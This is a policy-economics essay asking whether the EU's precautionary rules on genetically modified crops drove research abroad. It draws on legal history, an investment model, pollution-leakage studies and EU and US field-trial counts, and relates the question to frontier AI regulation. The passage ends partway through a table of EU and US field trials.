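# Does precautionary regulation push frontier research elsewhere? Evidence from European GMO rules and its bearing on AI

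## The question and the European rules on genetically modified crops

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by changing a plant's DNA in the laboratory, usually so that the plant survives a weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. The European Union (EU) has regulated these crops since 1990, more strictly than most other large economies. Its rules are a standard example of precautionary regulation because they restrict an activity before anyone has proven harm and require developers to show that their products are safe.

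Critics often cite Europe's rules on genetically modified crops as proof that precaution drives research abroad. The same argument comes up when a government considers acting alone on other new technologies, most recently frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which take very large amounts of computing power to train. According to this argument, if strict rules sent Europe's plant scientists to America, strict rules on AI would send AI developers abroad too, and the country with the rules would lose an industry without making anyone safer.

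"Drives research abroad" can mean several things. If European rules led a company in Ghent to stop developing a blight-resistant potato there and continue the same work in North Carolina, that would be relocation. If the company kept its scientists in Ghent but moved them to work on maize for Brazilian farmers, that would be redirection. If it dropped the potato and nobody elsewhere took it up, that would be suppression. The rules may also spread abroad, which would run against the claim. Foreign governments may copy them, or foreign exporters may follow them in all their markets to keep selling to Europeans. Political scientists call this the Brussels effect, de jure when governments copy the rules and de facto when firms comply with them.

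Which of these happened matters because relocated research still carries its risks, under someone else's supervision, while suppression removes both the risks and the benefits. A regulator worried about the risks might consider suppression a success, though a potato farmer would not. These outcomes can look much the same in Europe. We would expect European field trials to fall whether the Ghent company had moved, given up, or switched to Brazilian maize, which it would test in Brazil.

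### From laboratory to farm

In transgenesis, the older way of making a GM crop, a scientist inserts a gene from one organism, often a bacterium, into the DNA of a plant. In the 1980s biotechnologists expected an enormous variety of such plants, but farmers got a much narrower range. Herbicide tolerance and insect resistance account for 99 percent of the area under GM crops, according to a 2016 figure from the US National Academy of Sciences cited in *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022).

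Mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA without inserting a foreign gene. Since the 1950s breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few useful mutants. Gene editing aims for the same sort of change at a chosen spot. Usually an enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell's repair of the cut leaves an alteration. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that its co-inventor Jennifer Doudna has likened it to a surgical scalpel, in a comparison that makes transgenesis a blacksmith's hammer. EU law groups gene editing and related methods under the name new genomic techniques.

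A finished gene-edited plant often contains no foreign DNA, so a laboratory may be unable to tell it from a natural mutant. Supporters conclude that such plants should not fall under GMO law. Critics reply, according to Ely and colleagues, that the editing process often introduces foreign DNA temporarily and that the tools can also make unintended cuts.

Bringing a genetically modified crop to market takes years, whatever the method. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, estimate that research and development takes 8 to 12 years before sale. Scientists identify and isolate a gene, insert it or switch one off, and test the result in laboratory glassware and then, usually, in a greenhouse. The developer then runs small outdoor experiments, called field trials, to check whether the inserted gene stays stable over time, how the plant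 performs next to conventional varieties, and whether it endangers health or the environment. The results form the core of the file that regulators later assess. The company can sell seed, and traders can ship the harvest, only after the crop is approved.

### European law from 1990 to 2018

The EU's first law on releasing GMOs into the environment was Directive 90/220/EEC of April 1990. A directive binds the member states to a result, and they write their own national laws to achieve it. Anyone who wanted to plant a GMO outdoors had to notify a national authority first. The law covered an organism because of the technique used to make it. Some crops were approved. In 1998 the member states voted on MON810, a maize with a bacterial gene that protects it against certain caterpillars. Ten were in favour, one was against and four abstained, which was enough for approval.

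Approvals of new GM products then stopped. Unlabelled GM ingredients had appeared in British supermarkets in 1996, when public trust in food regulators was very low. The British government had just admitted that people could catch a fatal brain disease from beef infected with BSE. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, Italy, Luxembourg, France and Greece agreed to suspend all applications until the EU had a stricter law that also covered labelling and traceability. Germany and Belgium joined them in October 2001. No law banned new GM products in these years, which is why the episode is called the de facto moratorium. The timeline in the European Commission's *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide* dates it from 1998 to 2004. The moratorium applied to products for sale, and national authorities could still approve field trials, so no rule required the steep fall in trials over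 the same period.

The stricter law was the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002. It defines a GMO as any organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed in a way that would not happen through mating or natural recombination (the ordinary reshuffling of genes in reproduction). Under its step-by-step principle, developers may loosen containment and increase the scale of release only if the evaluation of the earlier steps gives no reason to stop.

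To run a field trial, a researcher applies to the authority of the country where the plants will be grown. The application contains a technical file, an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for further information, and a public consultation can add up to 30 days. Other member states receive a summary and may comment but not vote. The researcher can start only with written consent. The country must publish information on every trial on its territory, which opponents can also use to look for the trials.

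Under the directive, a developer seeking approval to sell a GMO must submit the results of its earlier releases of the same GMO "either inside or outside the Community", so foreign data count. But according to the preamble, no GMO should be considered for the market without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect. On a natural reading, a company can do much of its testing abroad, but a crop meant for European fields still needs trials under European conditions. A preamble guides interpretation and is not binding on its own, so this requirement has less legal force than it would in an article.

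Most decisions on whether GM products can be sold now follow the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003), which covers GM food and feed, including crops grown to produce them. Such a product needs authorisation before it can be marketed, and the applicant must have "adequately and sufficiently demonstrated" that it has no adverse effects on health or the environment. The application goes through a national authority to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific assessor. EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months, but the six months stop running whenever it asks the applicant for more information. For seed meant for planting, EFSA must ask a national authority to assess the environmental risk.

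EFSA's opinion is advisory. Within three months of receiving it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision. The Commission may weigh "other legitimate factors" besides the science, but must explain any departure from EFSA's view. The member states then vote on the draft in a standing committee and, if that vote does not settle the matter, again in an appeal committee. Adopting or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant at least 55 percent of the states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An authorisation lasts ten years, is renewable, and applies throughout the EU.

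The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) acknowledges that every vote on a GMO from the start of the 2003 regulation until April 2015 ended in "no opinion", meaning there was no qualified majority for or against. In 2012, only 82 of the 1,946 votes held by EU standing committees on all subjects ended that way. After a "no opinion" vote, the file goes back to the Commission, which case law obliges to decide within a reasonable time. The Commission has found no way to justify an EU-wide ban on products that EFSA considers safe, so it ends up authorising, on its own, products that many governments declined to support.

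Crops for planting have fared worse than food and feed. A maize known as 1507 went to the standing committee in 2009, where 6 states were in favour, 12 were against and 7 abstained. When it reached the Council of ministers in February 2014, the count was 5 in favour and 19 against, with 4 abstentions. The EU authorised three GMOs for cultivation between 1990 and 2015, and at the end of that period only MON810 was still authorised. Nine member states had invoked emergency clauses to keep it out.

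Those clauses require evidence of risk, which governments often did not have. *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave them two easier ways to prevent cultivation. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to exclude the country's territory, and the exclusion stands if the company does not object within 30 days. After authorisation, a government can still ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, town planning, socioeconomic impacts or public policy, but not because of health and environmental risks that EFSA has already assessed. It must send the draft ban to the Commission 75 days before adopting it, and the Commission can comment but cannot veto it.

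The opt-out covers only cultivation, not imports. According to the preamble, national bans should also not prevent biotechnology research, provided researchers take the necessary safety measures and do not undermine the grounds for the ban. The last condition can be read broadly, so a government that bans a GM maize to keep local seed pure could object to a trial plot for the same reason.

Gene editing came under these rules through a lawsuit. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight associations asked France's highest administrative court to strike down the French exemption for mutagenesis. They were concerned about oilseed rape and other plants that breeders had made herbicide-tolerant with newer methods. The French court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in July 2018 in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*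 (2018).

The judges first held that radiation, chemicals and gene editing all alter genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so the resulting plants are all GMOs. The 2001 directive exempts "mutagenesis" without saying which methods it means. Because exemptions must be read strictly, the judges used the preamble to limit this one to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that "have a long safety record". The exemption therefore covers radiation and chemicals but not methods that appeared, or were mostly developed, after 2001. The judges reasoned that direct changes to a plant's DNA can have the same effects as adding a foreign gene, and that the new methods produce modified varieties far faster and in far greater numbers. They concluded that the risks "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenesis, so exempting the new methods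 would fail to respect the precautionary principle.

The Court found that nobody had established the risks of gene-edited plants with certainty, which was enough to regulate them under a precautionary law, even without a finding that they are dangerous. The French government had argued that the alleged risks come from how farmers use herbicide-tolerant plants, however the plants were produced, and that targeted mutations resemble spontaneous ones. The biotech industry made similar arguments, according to Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018). They had a point about consistency, since a rape plant made herbicide-tolerant by radiation is exempt, while one with the identical mutation from CRISPR must go through the full procedure. The judges left member states free to regulate the exempt plants too, within the limits of free trade inside the EU, but that removes the inconsistency only by adding more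 rules.

After the ruling, gene-edited plants could still be tested in the field and sold, but like transgenic plants they needed consent for each field trial and authorisation before sale. This was the law until June 2026, when the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which created a simpler route for edited plants that meet criteria for equivalence to conventional ones.

### The American contrast

The United States settled its approach in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among existing agencies under statutes they already had. The Department of Agriculture assessed whether a plant could be a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency assessed any pesticide it contained, including one the plant makes itself, and the Food and Drug Administration invited companies to submit to a voluntary review before sale. In a 2004 interview quoted by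 Ely and colleagues, an EPA scientist described the job as "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole", because Congress had written the pesticide laws for chemicals.

Scholars call the American system product-based and the European one process-based. In Europe, whether a plant falls under the rules depends on how the developer made it, whereas in America it has mainly depended on the plant's characteristics. The distinction is not absolute. European assessors also examine the finished plant, case by case, and a 2016 US labelling law defines bioengineered food partly by the method used to make it, although that law does not affect safety approval.

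This made a large difference for gene editing. American farmers have grown an edited oilseed rape from Cibus since 2015, and the plant pest rules do not apply to it. By 2016 the Department of Agriculture had also cleared a CRISPR-edited maize and a non-browning mushroom for sale without its oversight. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that European GMO law applied in full to plants of the same type.

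### Rules on places and rules on markets

EU law does not treat all work with GMOs alike. The main distinctions are these:

| Activity | Main EU rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and closed greenhouse | Outside the rules on release, if containment limits contact with people and the environment | National authorities |
| Field trial | Directive 2001/18, part B | The authority of the country where the trial takes place |
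| Cultivation | Regulation 1829/2003 and the 2015 opt-out | The Commission, after EFSA's opinion and the states' vote; each government may exclude its own territory |
| Import as food or feed | Regulation 1829/2003 | The Commission, after EFSA's opinion and the states' vote; the opt-out does not apply |

The differences reflect the legislators' concerns. Living plants reproduce and cross borders, and the damage may be irreversible, so the rules become stricter once a plant leaves the greenhouse. Cultivation also affects land use and local farming, which national governments wanted to control. But separate import rules in each country would have broken up the common market, in which goods circulate freely.

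As a result, Europe grows almost no GM crops but feeds its animals on them. In 2013 European farmers planted MON810 maize on 148,660 hectares, or 1.5 percent of the EU's maize area, and more than nine tenths of that was in Spain. In the same year the EU imported over 60 percent of the plant protein it needed, chiefly as soybeans and soya meal. About 90 percent of those imports came from countries where GM varieties covered about nine tenths of the soybean land, and Brazil and Argentina were the largest suppliers. Non-GM feed cost roughly 40 euros more per tonne on long-term contracts and up to 100 euros more on the spot market. Shoppers see little of this, since meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no GM label. A speaker in an October debate (European Parliament, 2015) pointed out that farmers use the imported soya even in countries that vote against authorising it.

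The Ghent company would face two types of rule. Location-based rules apply to work done inside a territory. For example, the company needs the Belgian authority's consent to test its potato in a field in Flanders, but not in North Carolina. Market-access rules apply to whatever is sold in a territory, wherever it was developed, so a company can't avoid them by moving its laboratory. Imported GM soybeans, for instance, need authorisation even if they come from an American company that has never employed a scientist in Europe.

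The rules on approval for cultivation are partly a condition of market access and partly a restriction on what can be grown in a particular place. A seed company needs approval to sell in Europe, no matter where it bred the variety. If a country has opted out, the rules also limit what a farmer there can plant in a given field.

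## What economic reasoning predicts

A company that develops a new crop spends money for years before it earns any. Regulation affects how much the company spends, how long it waits and how likely it is to earn anything. Economists have modeled how companies decide whether to make such an investment, and they have written more on the similar question of whether factories leave countries with strict pollution rules.

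### The company's decision

*The Economics of Regulating New Plant Breeding Technologies* (Wesseler, Politiek and Zilberman, 2019) divides the life of a new plant variety into four phases: research and development, approval, marketing, and liability for any harm after sale. Each phase has its own costs, length and uncertainty, and a company invests if it expects the whole sequence to be profitable. Regulation can affect all four phases. Conditions on field trials make research slower and more expensive, and approval costs money and delays sales. Labelling rules and rules that separate GM fields from conventional ones reduce potential earnings from the seed. A company that might have to pay for damage later also has a reason to take precautions beyond those regulators require.

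Approval and liability are two ways of controlling the same risk. Approval can prevent harm, but uniform standards are too strict for some products and too lax for others. The regulator also knows less about the plant than the developer does, and asking for more data to close that gap adds cost and delay. Liability lets the developer use its own knowledge. In theory, liability would be enough on its own if courts could always identify who caused the damage and make them pay its full cost. Since they can't, a mixture of the two can do better than either alone, but the right mixture is hard to find.

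A stripped-down version of the model fits on one line:

Net value today = V / (1 + r)^t − R − A

V is the crop's value on the day it goes on sale, minus marketing costs and expected liability. R is the cost of research, A the cost of approval, t the number of years until launch, and r the yearly return the company needs on its money. For simplicity, we assume the company pays for research and approval at the start.

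Suppose the Ghent company's potato would be worth €40 million at launch, the research costs €10 million, and the company needs a return of 8 percent a year. If approval costs €10 million and the launch is ten years away, the €40 million is worth €18.5 million today, and the project loses about €1.5 million. If approval costs €1 million and the launch is two years away, the €40 million is worth €34.3 million today, and the project gains about €23 million. The longer delay accounts for almost €16 million of the nearly €25 million difference, and the higher approval cost accounts for the other €9 million.

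The company also has to consider that regulators may reject the potato or never reach a decision. Even with the cheap two-year procedure, the potato is worth developing only if its chance of approval is above about 32 percent. A government could therefore stop the project just by being unpredictable, even if its procedure is cheap and quick.

The timing of the rule also matters. If the company has already spent its €10 million on research, it cannot recover that money. Going through the slow procedure would cost another €10 million and bring in €18.5 million in today's money, so the company carries on. A strict new rule might therefore leave most current projects running but reduce the number of new ones, an effect that would show up years later.

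### What approval takes in practice

Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2017), in *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States*, measured how long GM crops took to get through the European and American approval procedures. The European procedure took 1,763 days on average, or just under five years, between 1996 and 2015. The American procedure took 1,321 days for crops that entered it up to 1997 and 2,467 days, or nearly seven years, for those that entered later.

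The American and European figures count from different points, so the longer American figure doesn't show that American approval is slower. The American count begins with the first field trials, which a developer would need to run in any case. The European count begins when the company submits its application, usually with field data it has already collected abroad, and almost all of those applications were for import, not planting. The closest American equivalent is the stage after the company petitions the Department of Agriculture to release the crop from regulation. In the later period that stage averaged 889 days, about half the European figure.

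More recent European times are similar. Beghin, This and Jones (2024), in *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes*, looked at opinions on food and feed that EFSA issued in 2022 and 2023 and found that they took about four years on average. They counted one maize twice, but removing the duplicate barely changes the result. Individual cases took from 19 months to just over six years, and none of these times includes the member states' vote that follows. For cultivation, breeders told the European Commission that the risk assessment takes six years on average (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2023).

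Costs are harder to establish because companies keep them secret. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collects the published estimates. The most detailed come from Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007), who used company data and real application files to estimate that approval for an insect-resistant GM maize cost $6.8–14.8 million in the United States and $6.9–14.5 million in the EU. Their figures for Argentina, Japan and the Philippines are almost the same, which suggests that most of the money goes on one set of safety tests that a company can submit everywhere. If so, adding up the national figures would count the same tests several times. It would also mean that Europe's procedure is not especially expensive, and that its extra burden comes mainly from delay and uncertainty.

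Other estimates for Europe are higher. The European Commission estimates that authorisation costs €6–20 million, and that authorisation for cultivation costs €17.5–28 million, though the cultivation range comes from a single company. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2023), which checks the quality of its impact assessments, reproduced a draft estimate in *Legislation for plants produced by certain new genomic techniques* that breeders would save €10–11 million per plant if they could notify the authorities of a gene-edited plant instead of seeking full approval. The Board criticised the draft for lacking a comprehensive overview of costs and benefits.

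CropLife International, the trade federation of the large seed and pesticide companies, has commissioned two surveys of the full cost of launching a new GM trait worldwide. The first, of six companies in 2011, put it at $136 million, including $35 million for regulation. The second, conducted in 2022 by the consultancy AgbioInvestor, covered BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta. The total had fallen to $115 million, but the regulatory part had risen to $43 million. According to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022), the time from discovery to sale had grown from 13.1 to 16.5 years, and regulation took up just over half of it. Both surveys rely on figures from companies that want lighter rules. They also assume permission to plant in two countries and to import into at least five, so neither gives the cost of European approval alone.

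By these figures, the ten-year wait in the potato example looks long, but the €10 million cost looks moderate. At €10 million and six years, the potato would gain about €5 million and the company would go ahead. At €17.5 million and six years, it would lose about €2 million. Europe's rules can therefore make a crop of this size unprofitable, but a somewhat more valuable one would still be worth developing.

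Beghin and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for gene-edited crops, with funding from the US Department of Agriculture. They compared how much a crop must earn each year to cover its costs when regulators treat it as a GMO and when they treat it as a conventionally bred plant. They made three estimates, using expert opinion on a generic crop, the 2022 industry survey, and the experience of French public researchers with grapevines. The required revenue ranged from under $1 million a year to over $30 million, but GMO rules multiplied it by a similar factor in each case, between 2.48 and 2.76. Some of that increase comes from an assumption that buyers adopt GMO-regulated crops more slowly, which partly reflects public opinion and would not disappear if the law changed.

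Studies of actual crops also find that delays reduce benefits more than higher approval costs do. Phillips and Williams describe research on four GM crops in the Philippines, where a fourfold increase in the cash cost of approval reduced the crops' total net benefits by 1 to 7 percent. A three-year delay reduced them by 34 percent for an insect-resistant rice and by 93 percent for a virus-resistant tomato.

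A fixed cost is also easier to recover on a crop that sells in large volumes. Phillips and Williams estimate that in at least 40 maize-growing countries, a company earning $10 per hectare would not recover even the lowest likely approval costs within ten years. They note that regulators have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on safety grounds, and that in many small markets nobody has applied for approval. Approval costs are even larger relative to research costs for gene-edited crops, which are cheap to develop. The Commission's assessment estimates that developing an edited potato variety costs about €0.5 million, so full approval would cost at least twelve times as much.

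### What happens to the laboratory

Suppose the potato suits only European fields and shoppers, and the company faces the slow procedure. If it moved its laboratory from Ghent to North Carolina, it would still need some trials in Europe and full European approval, at the same cost and after the same wait, so it would still expect to lose €1.5 million. Moving would help only if research were cheaper in America by more than that loss, for example because European field trials were unusually slow or protesters kept destroying them. Otherwise the company drops the potato, and the research is suppressed.

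Now suppose that American farmers would also buy a blight-resistant potato, in a market worth €25 million, and that approval there costs €1 million and takes two years. Developing the potato for that market would gain the company about €10 million, so it will want to go ahead. It can do the laboratory work in either place, because American approval does not depend on where a plant was bred. If the scientists and greenhouses are in Ghent, the cheapest choice may be redirection, which means leaving them there and running the field trials in Idaho. The trials have to take place in the soil and climate where the crop will grow, but the company would move the laboratory only for another reason, such as lower wages or the convenience of having breeders near the trial plots.

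Once the company has developed the potato for America, it may seek approval to sell it in Europe. The research is already paid for, so the company would spend €10 million on European approval and bring in €18.5 million in today's money. A crop that was not worth developing for Europe can therefore still be worth selling there. In that case, Europeans would mostly be offered GM crops that companies had designed for other markets.

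Wesseler and colleagues rightly conclude that regulatory differences between countries give breeders different investment incentives, but we can't infer from this where breeders will work. Market-access rules mainly affect which crops a company develops, whereas location-based rules affect where it develops them.

### Leakage, and the evidence from pollution

Economists measure this displacement with a leakage rate, which is the increase a rule causes in an activity elsewhere, divided by the decrease it causes at home. Suppose a rule cuts field trials in Europe from 100 a year to 60. Meanwhile, trials abroad rise from 200 a year to 230, but they would have reached 220 without the European rule. The rule caused 10 extra trials abroad and removed 40 at home, so the leakage rate is 25 percent. Someone who attributed all the foreign growth to the European rule would get 75 percent.

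The result depends on what we count. If the Ghent company keeps its laboratory but moves its trials to Idaho, we would find leakage by counting trials but not by counting scientists. The leakage rate also doesn't measure risk. If each of the 10 extra trials abroad were four times as dangerous as a European one, they would cancel the whole reduction in risk, even at a leakage rate of 25 percent.

Most of what economists know about leakage comes from studies of pollution rules. The evidence supports a mild version of the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that dirty industries move to countries with lax rules. Strict rules have some effect on trade and investment but seldom decide where an industry ends up. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases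 in net imports from Canada and Mexico. In a 2010 study of US multinationals, Rema Hanna found that companies subject to the tighter Clean Air Act increased their foreign assets by about 5 percent and their foreign output by about 9 percent. Other researchers explain that the effects are not larger because many of the most polluting industries, such as cement, have heavy plants and high transport costs and so are among the hardest to move.

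Carbon emissions are the best-studied case. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 25 studies, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that estimated leakage rates for climate policies typically lay between 5 and 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. These estimates come from economic models, and studies of actual outcomes disagree. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, went on to import about 8 percent more carbon, embodied in goods from countries without targets. But a 2022 study of more than 1,100 multinational companies by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had led the companies to shift emissions out of Europe. Carbon prices were low in the years the study covered, and the companies received many free permits.

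Crop research differs from cement production in two ways that affect leakage. A research team is much easier to move than a kiln, which should increase leakage. But a seed company that moves abroad must still follow EU rules on the seeds it sells in Europe, which should reduce leakage. By contrast, a cement maker who moved from Spain to Morocco could, for many years, escape the carbon price and still sell to Spanish builders. The EU has since put a carbon charge on imported cement, steel and some other goods, which makes its climate policy more like its GMO policy. Given these two differences, we should expect something like a pollution haven effect for field trials, and much less of one for laboratories whose only customers are European.

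### Could strict rules help, or spread?

Michael Porter, a business economist at Harvard, and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that strict regulation can make companies more competitive. They reasoned that pollution is often a sign of waste, and that managers overlook ways to reduce it until a rule forces them to look. They added that a country that regulates early gives its companies a head start if other countries follow. Critics replied that companies seeking profit would not overlook such large savings. Paul Lanoie and colleagues tested the idea in 2011 with a survey of about 4,200 facilities in seven industrial countries. Strict environmental policy was associated with more environmental research, but overall the gains did not cover the cost of complying.

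Porter wanted rules that set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it. European GMO law is a poor fit because its requirements depend on the breeder's technique. A developer who makes a GM plant safer may have an easier assessment but still has to go through it. The surest way to avoid the full procedure is to use an exempt method, such as radiation or ordinary crossing, so the law may stimulate research on those methods. That would help European breeders only if the exempt methods were nearly as good. In the survey that accompanies their model, Wesseler and colleagues found that only 15 percent of Dutch plant breeders had adopted equally important alternatives to CRISPR.

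Strict rules may also spread. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University who coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012, argues that a jurisdiction can set standards for the world on its own if five conditions hold:

- Its market is so large that foreign companies would rather adapt than leave.
- It has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses rules stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that meets them meets the others too.
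- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Bradford calls such targets inelastic.
- Companies find it impossible or too expensive to make one version of a product for the strict market and another for the rest. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

When all five conditions hold, companies voluntarily follow the strict rules everywhere. Exporters who have already paid to comply may then press their own governments to adopt similar rules, so that domestic competitors have to pay as well.

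The EU clearly meets the first three conditions for GM crops. The fourth holds for market-access rules, because European shoppers and livestock don't move, but it is weaker for field trial permits, because a company can run its trials elsewhere. The fifth is doubtful, because a farmer can grow GM soybeans for one buyer and conventional ones for another if someone pays to keep them apart. The European Commission cites research on rapeseed oil and maize starch that found separation raised the price of the non-GM product by 7 to 14 percent. Separation is therefore expensive but feasible, which gives exporters less reason to give up GM crops altogether. Gene-edited crops may be harder to separate, because laboratories often can't identify them.

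### Telling the outcomes apart

Each outcome should leave different traces:

| Outcome | In Europe | Elsewhere | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Projects and laboratories close | The same work continues | The same teams, plants or patent families reappear abroad |
| Redirection | Laboratories stay, field trials fall | Trials rise in the new target markets | European laboratories work on crops and traits for foreign farmers |
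| Suppression | Projects close or never start | No matching increase | Crops of mainly European interest go undeveloped everywhere |
| Brussels effect | No particular change in research | Companies or governments adopt EU standards | Companies apply EU rules to goods they never send to Europe, or foreign laws copy the EU's text |

Suppression is the hardest to observe, because a project that never started leaves no record, but the model allows an indirect test. Companies should redirect or relocate work on crops that also sell well outside Europe, such as maize, and abandon work on crops whose main market is European. If work on both kinds of crop declined equally in Europe and grew for neither abroad, something other than the choice of market would probably explain the decline.

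Public opinion complicates any such test, because it affects the same calculation. If supermarkets refused to stock the Ghent company's potato and its value at launch fell from €40 million to €12 million, the company would lose money even if approval cost only €1 million and took two years. It would drop the project, and the trial records would look the same as under a strict law.

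## What field trial records show

Since October 1991, EU governments have had to send the European Commission a summary of every application (a "notification" in EU law) to run a field trial. The Commission's Joint Research Centre keeps these summaries in a register, so we know more about field trials than about most other stages of European crop research. If precaution drove trials abroad, European notifications should have fallen and other countries should have recorded a matching rise.

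### European trials since 1991

Notifications rose from 1991 to a peak of 264 in 1997, according to the European Commission's study of field trials. Lheureux and Menrad, who read the register's summaries one by one, found 61 in 2001. That was 76 percent fewer than in 1998, which implies about 254 that year. Notifications reached their lowest point, 56, in 2002.

The moratorium on new products ended in 2004, and notifications climbed back to 111 by 2007, partly because the EU had enlarged. Countries that joined in 2004 and 2007, mainly Romania and Hungary, received 31 of the 111, so notifications in the fifteen older member states had recovered only to about 80 a year, less than a third of the peak.

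Field trial notifications then collapsed a second time, falling further than before. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, dates this collapse from 2010 and finds that notifications fell by 89 percent in eight years, to about ten a year between 2014 and 2018. They have stayed at that level. Zimny (2023), in *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques*, counts about 81 a year in the decade to 2012 and about 10 a year in the decade after.

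Most of the remaining trials are now of gene-edited plants. Applications to trial older, transgenic plants fell from over 250 in some years of the late 1990s to very few by 2025, according to *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) by Testbiotech, a German institute critical of genetic engineering. Testbiotech also counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants since 2016, but that total includes Britain, which has left the EU and relaxed its rules.

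Notifications doubled in five years and later fell by nine tenths under the same directive, so the wording of the trial rules can't explain both changes. The EU did not rewrite those rules in 2010, and its directive making it easier for governments to ban cultivation came in 2015, after most of the second fall. Something else must have changed, such as the prospects for approval, the way national authorities applied the rules, or the strength of public opposition.

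### Why published counts differ

Published figures for the same year often disagree because people count different things. For 2001, Lheureux and Menrad give 61 notifications, whereas a European commissioner, who included organisms other than plants, gave 88. Ichim leaves out applications that applicants later withdrew. Figures can also be incomplete for the years just before publication. The Commission's study, published soon after the end of 2007, gives 867 American trials for that year and a peak of 1,141 in 2002. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture later gave 932 for 2007 and 1,194 for 2002 (Fernandez-Cornejo, Wechsler and colleagues (2014), in *Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*).

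A bigger problem is that notifications vary in how many years and fields they cover. In most of Europe, one notification can cover several years. The average was 2.6 years in the 1990s and 3.8 years under the directive that took effect in 2002. American developers have to file every year. Between 2002 and 2007, France's 73 notifications covered 545 sites, while Hungary's 26 covered 63.

Comparisons over unequal periods can make Europe's deficit look larger than it is. *Transgenic Potatoes for Potato Cyst Nematode Control Can Replace Pesticide Use*, a report on a British trial, compares just over 730 EU trials in 2002–09 with 16,049 American records, a ratio of 22 to one. But the American total starts from the first application in the 1980s. Figures in Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues give about 7,300 American records for 2002–09 alone, which lowers the ratio to ten to one. Allowing for the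 longer European notifications as well lowers it to roughly three to one.

### Why trials fell when only approvals had stopped

Lheureux and Menrad attribute the first collapse mainly to the moratorium. That is puzzling at first sight, because the moratorium did not cover trials.

It is fairly clear why the moratorium would discourage company trials, since a company has little reason to pay for testing a crop that regulators may never approve. The moratorium should have affected universities much less, because a university that wants to know how a gene behaves outdoors has no product to sell.

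The register fits this explanation. The Commission's study sorts applicants into large companies, small companies and research establishments, which include universities. From 1991 to 2001, large companies submitted about 65 percent of notifications and research establishments 16 percent. By 2003 large companies' share had fallen to around 35 percent and research establishments' share had risen to about half. In 2007 large companies submitted almost 80 percent and research establishments 15 percent.

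Because the total number of notifications changed, rough counts show the trend more clearly than shares. If the average shares for the 1990s held in the peak year of 1997, large companies submitted about 170 notifications that year and public researchers about 40. In 2003 the companies submitted about 20 and the researchers a little under 30. In 2007 the figures were about 90 and 17. Large companies therefore account for most of the collapse and all of the recovery. Their notifications fell when approvals stopped and recovered to about half the 1997 level when approvals resumed, while those from public researchers fell throughout.

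Legal confusion probably added to the fall. Twelve of the fifteen governments missed the October 2002 deadline for writing the stricter directive into national law, as CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reported the following spring. For a while, applicants in those countries could not be sure what their authorities would require, and companies named legal uncertainty as a reason for cancelling projects. All 56 notifications in 2002 were submitted under the old directive.

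The public researchers' retreat continued after the moratorium, so it needs another explanation. According to the report on the British potato trial, the directive requires the same detailed data and risk assessment for a small scientific experiment as for a large trial late in a product's development. Unlike a university department, a seed company can spread that work over a crop it hopes to sell for planting on millions of hectares. The directive allows simpler procedures for plants and ecosystems that regulators already know well, but according to Zimny nobody had used them by 2023. In the United States, by contrast, plants that meet six criteria go through a shortened procedure.

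The Commission's study also mentions the cost of land and staff, vandalism, and the possibility that GM plants had become less interesting to scientists. American figures give some support to causes outside Europe. Large agrochemical companies' share of American trials rose from 37 percent in 1998 to 66 percent in 2002, according to figures from the consultancy bio-era that the campaign group GMWatch republished. Smaller developers' share was falling in America too, under much lighter rules, although mergers may explain part of the change.

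### Did the trials move to America?

Lheureux and Menrad expected large companies to "continue relocating their research" and their trials outside the EU. This was a forecast. The register they analysed covers only Europe, so it can't tell us whether a trial that disappeared from France turned up in Iowa. For that we need American figures:

| Year | EU notifications | US field releases |
|---|---|---|
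| 1997 | 264 | 763 |
| 1998 | about 254 | 1,071 |
| 2001 | 61 | 1,083 |
| 2002 | 56 | 1,194 |
| 2007 | 111 | 932 |

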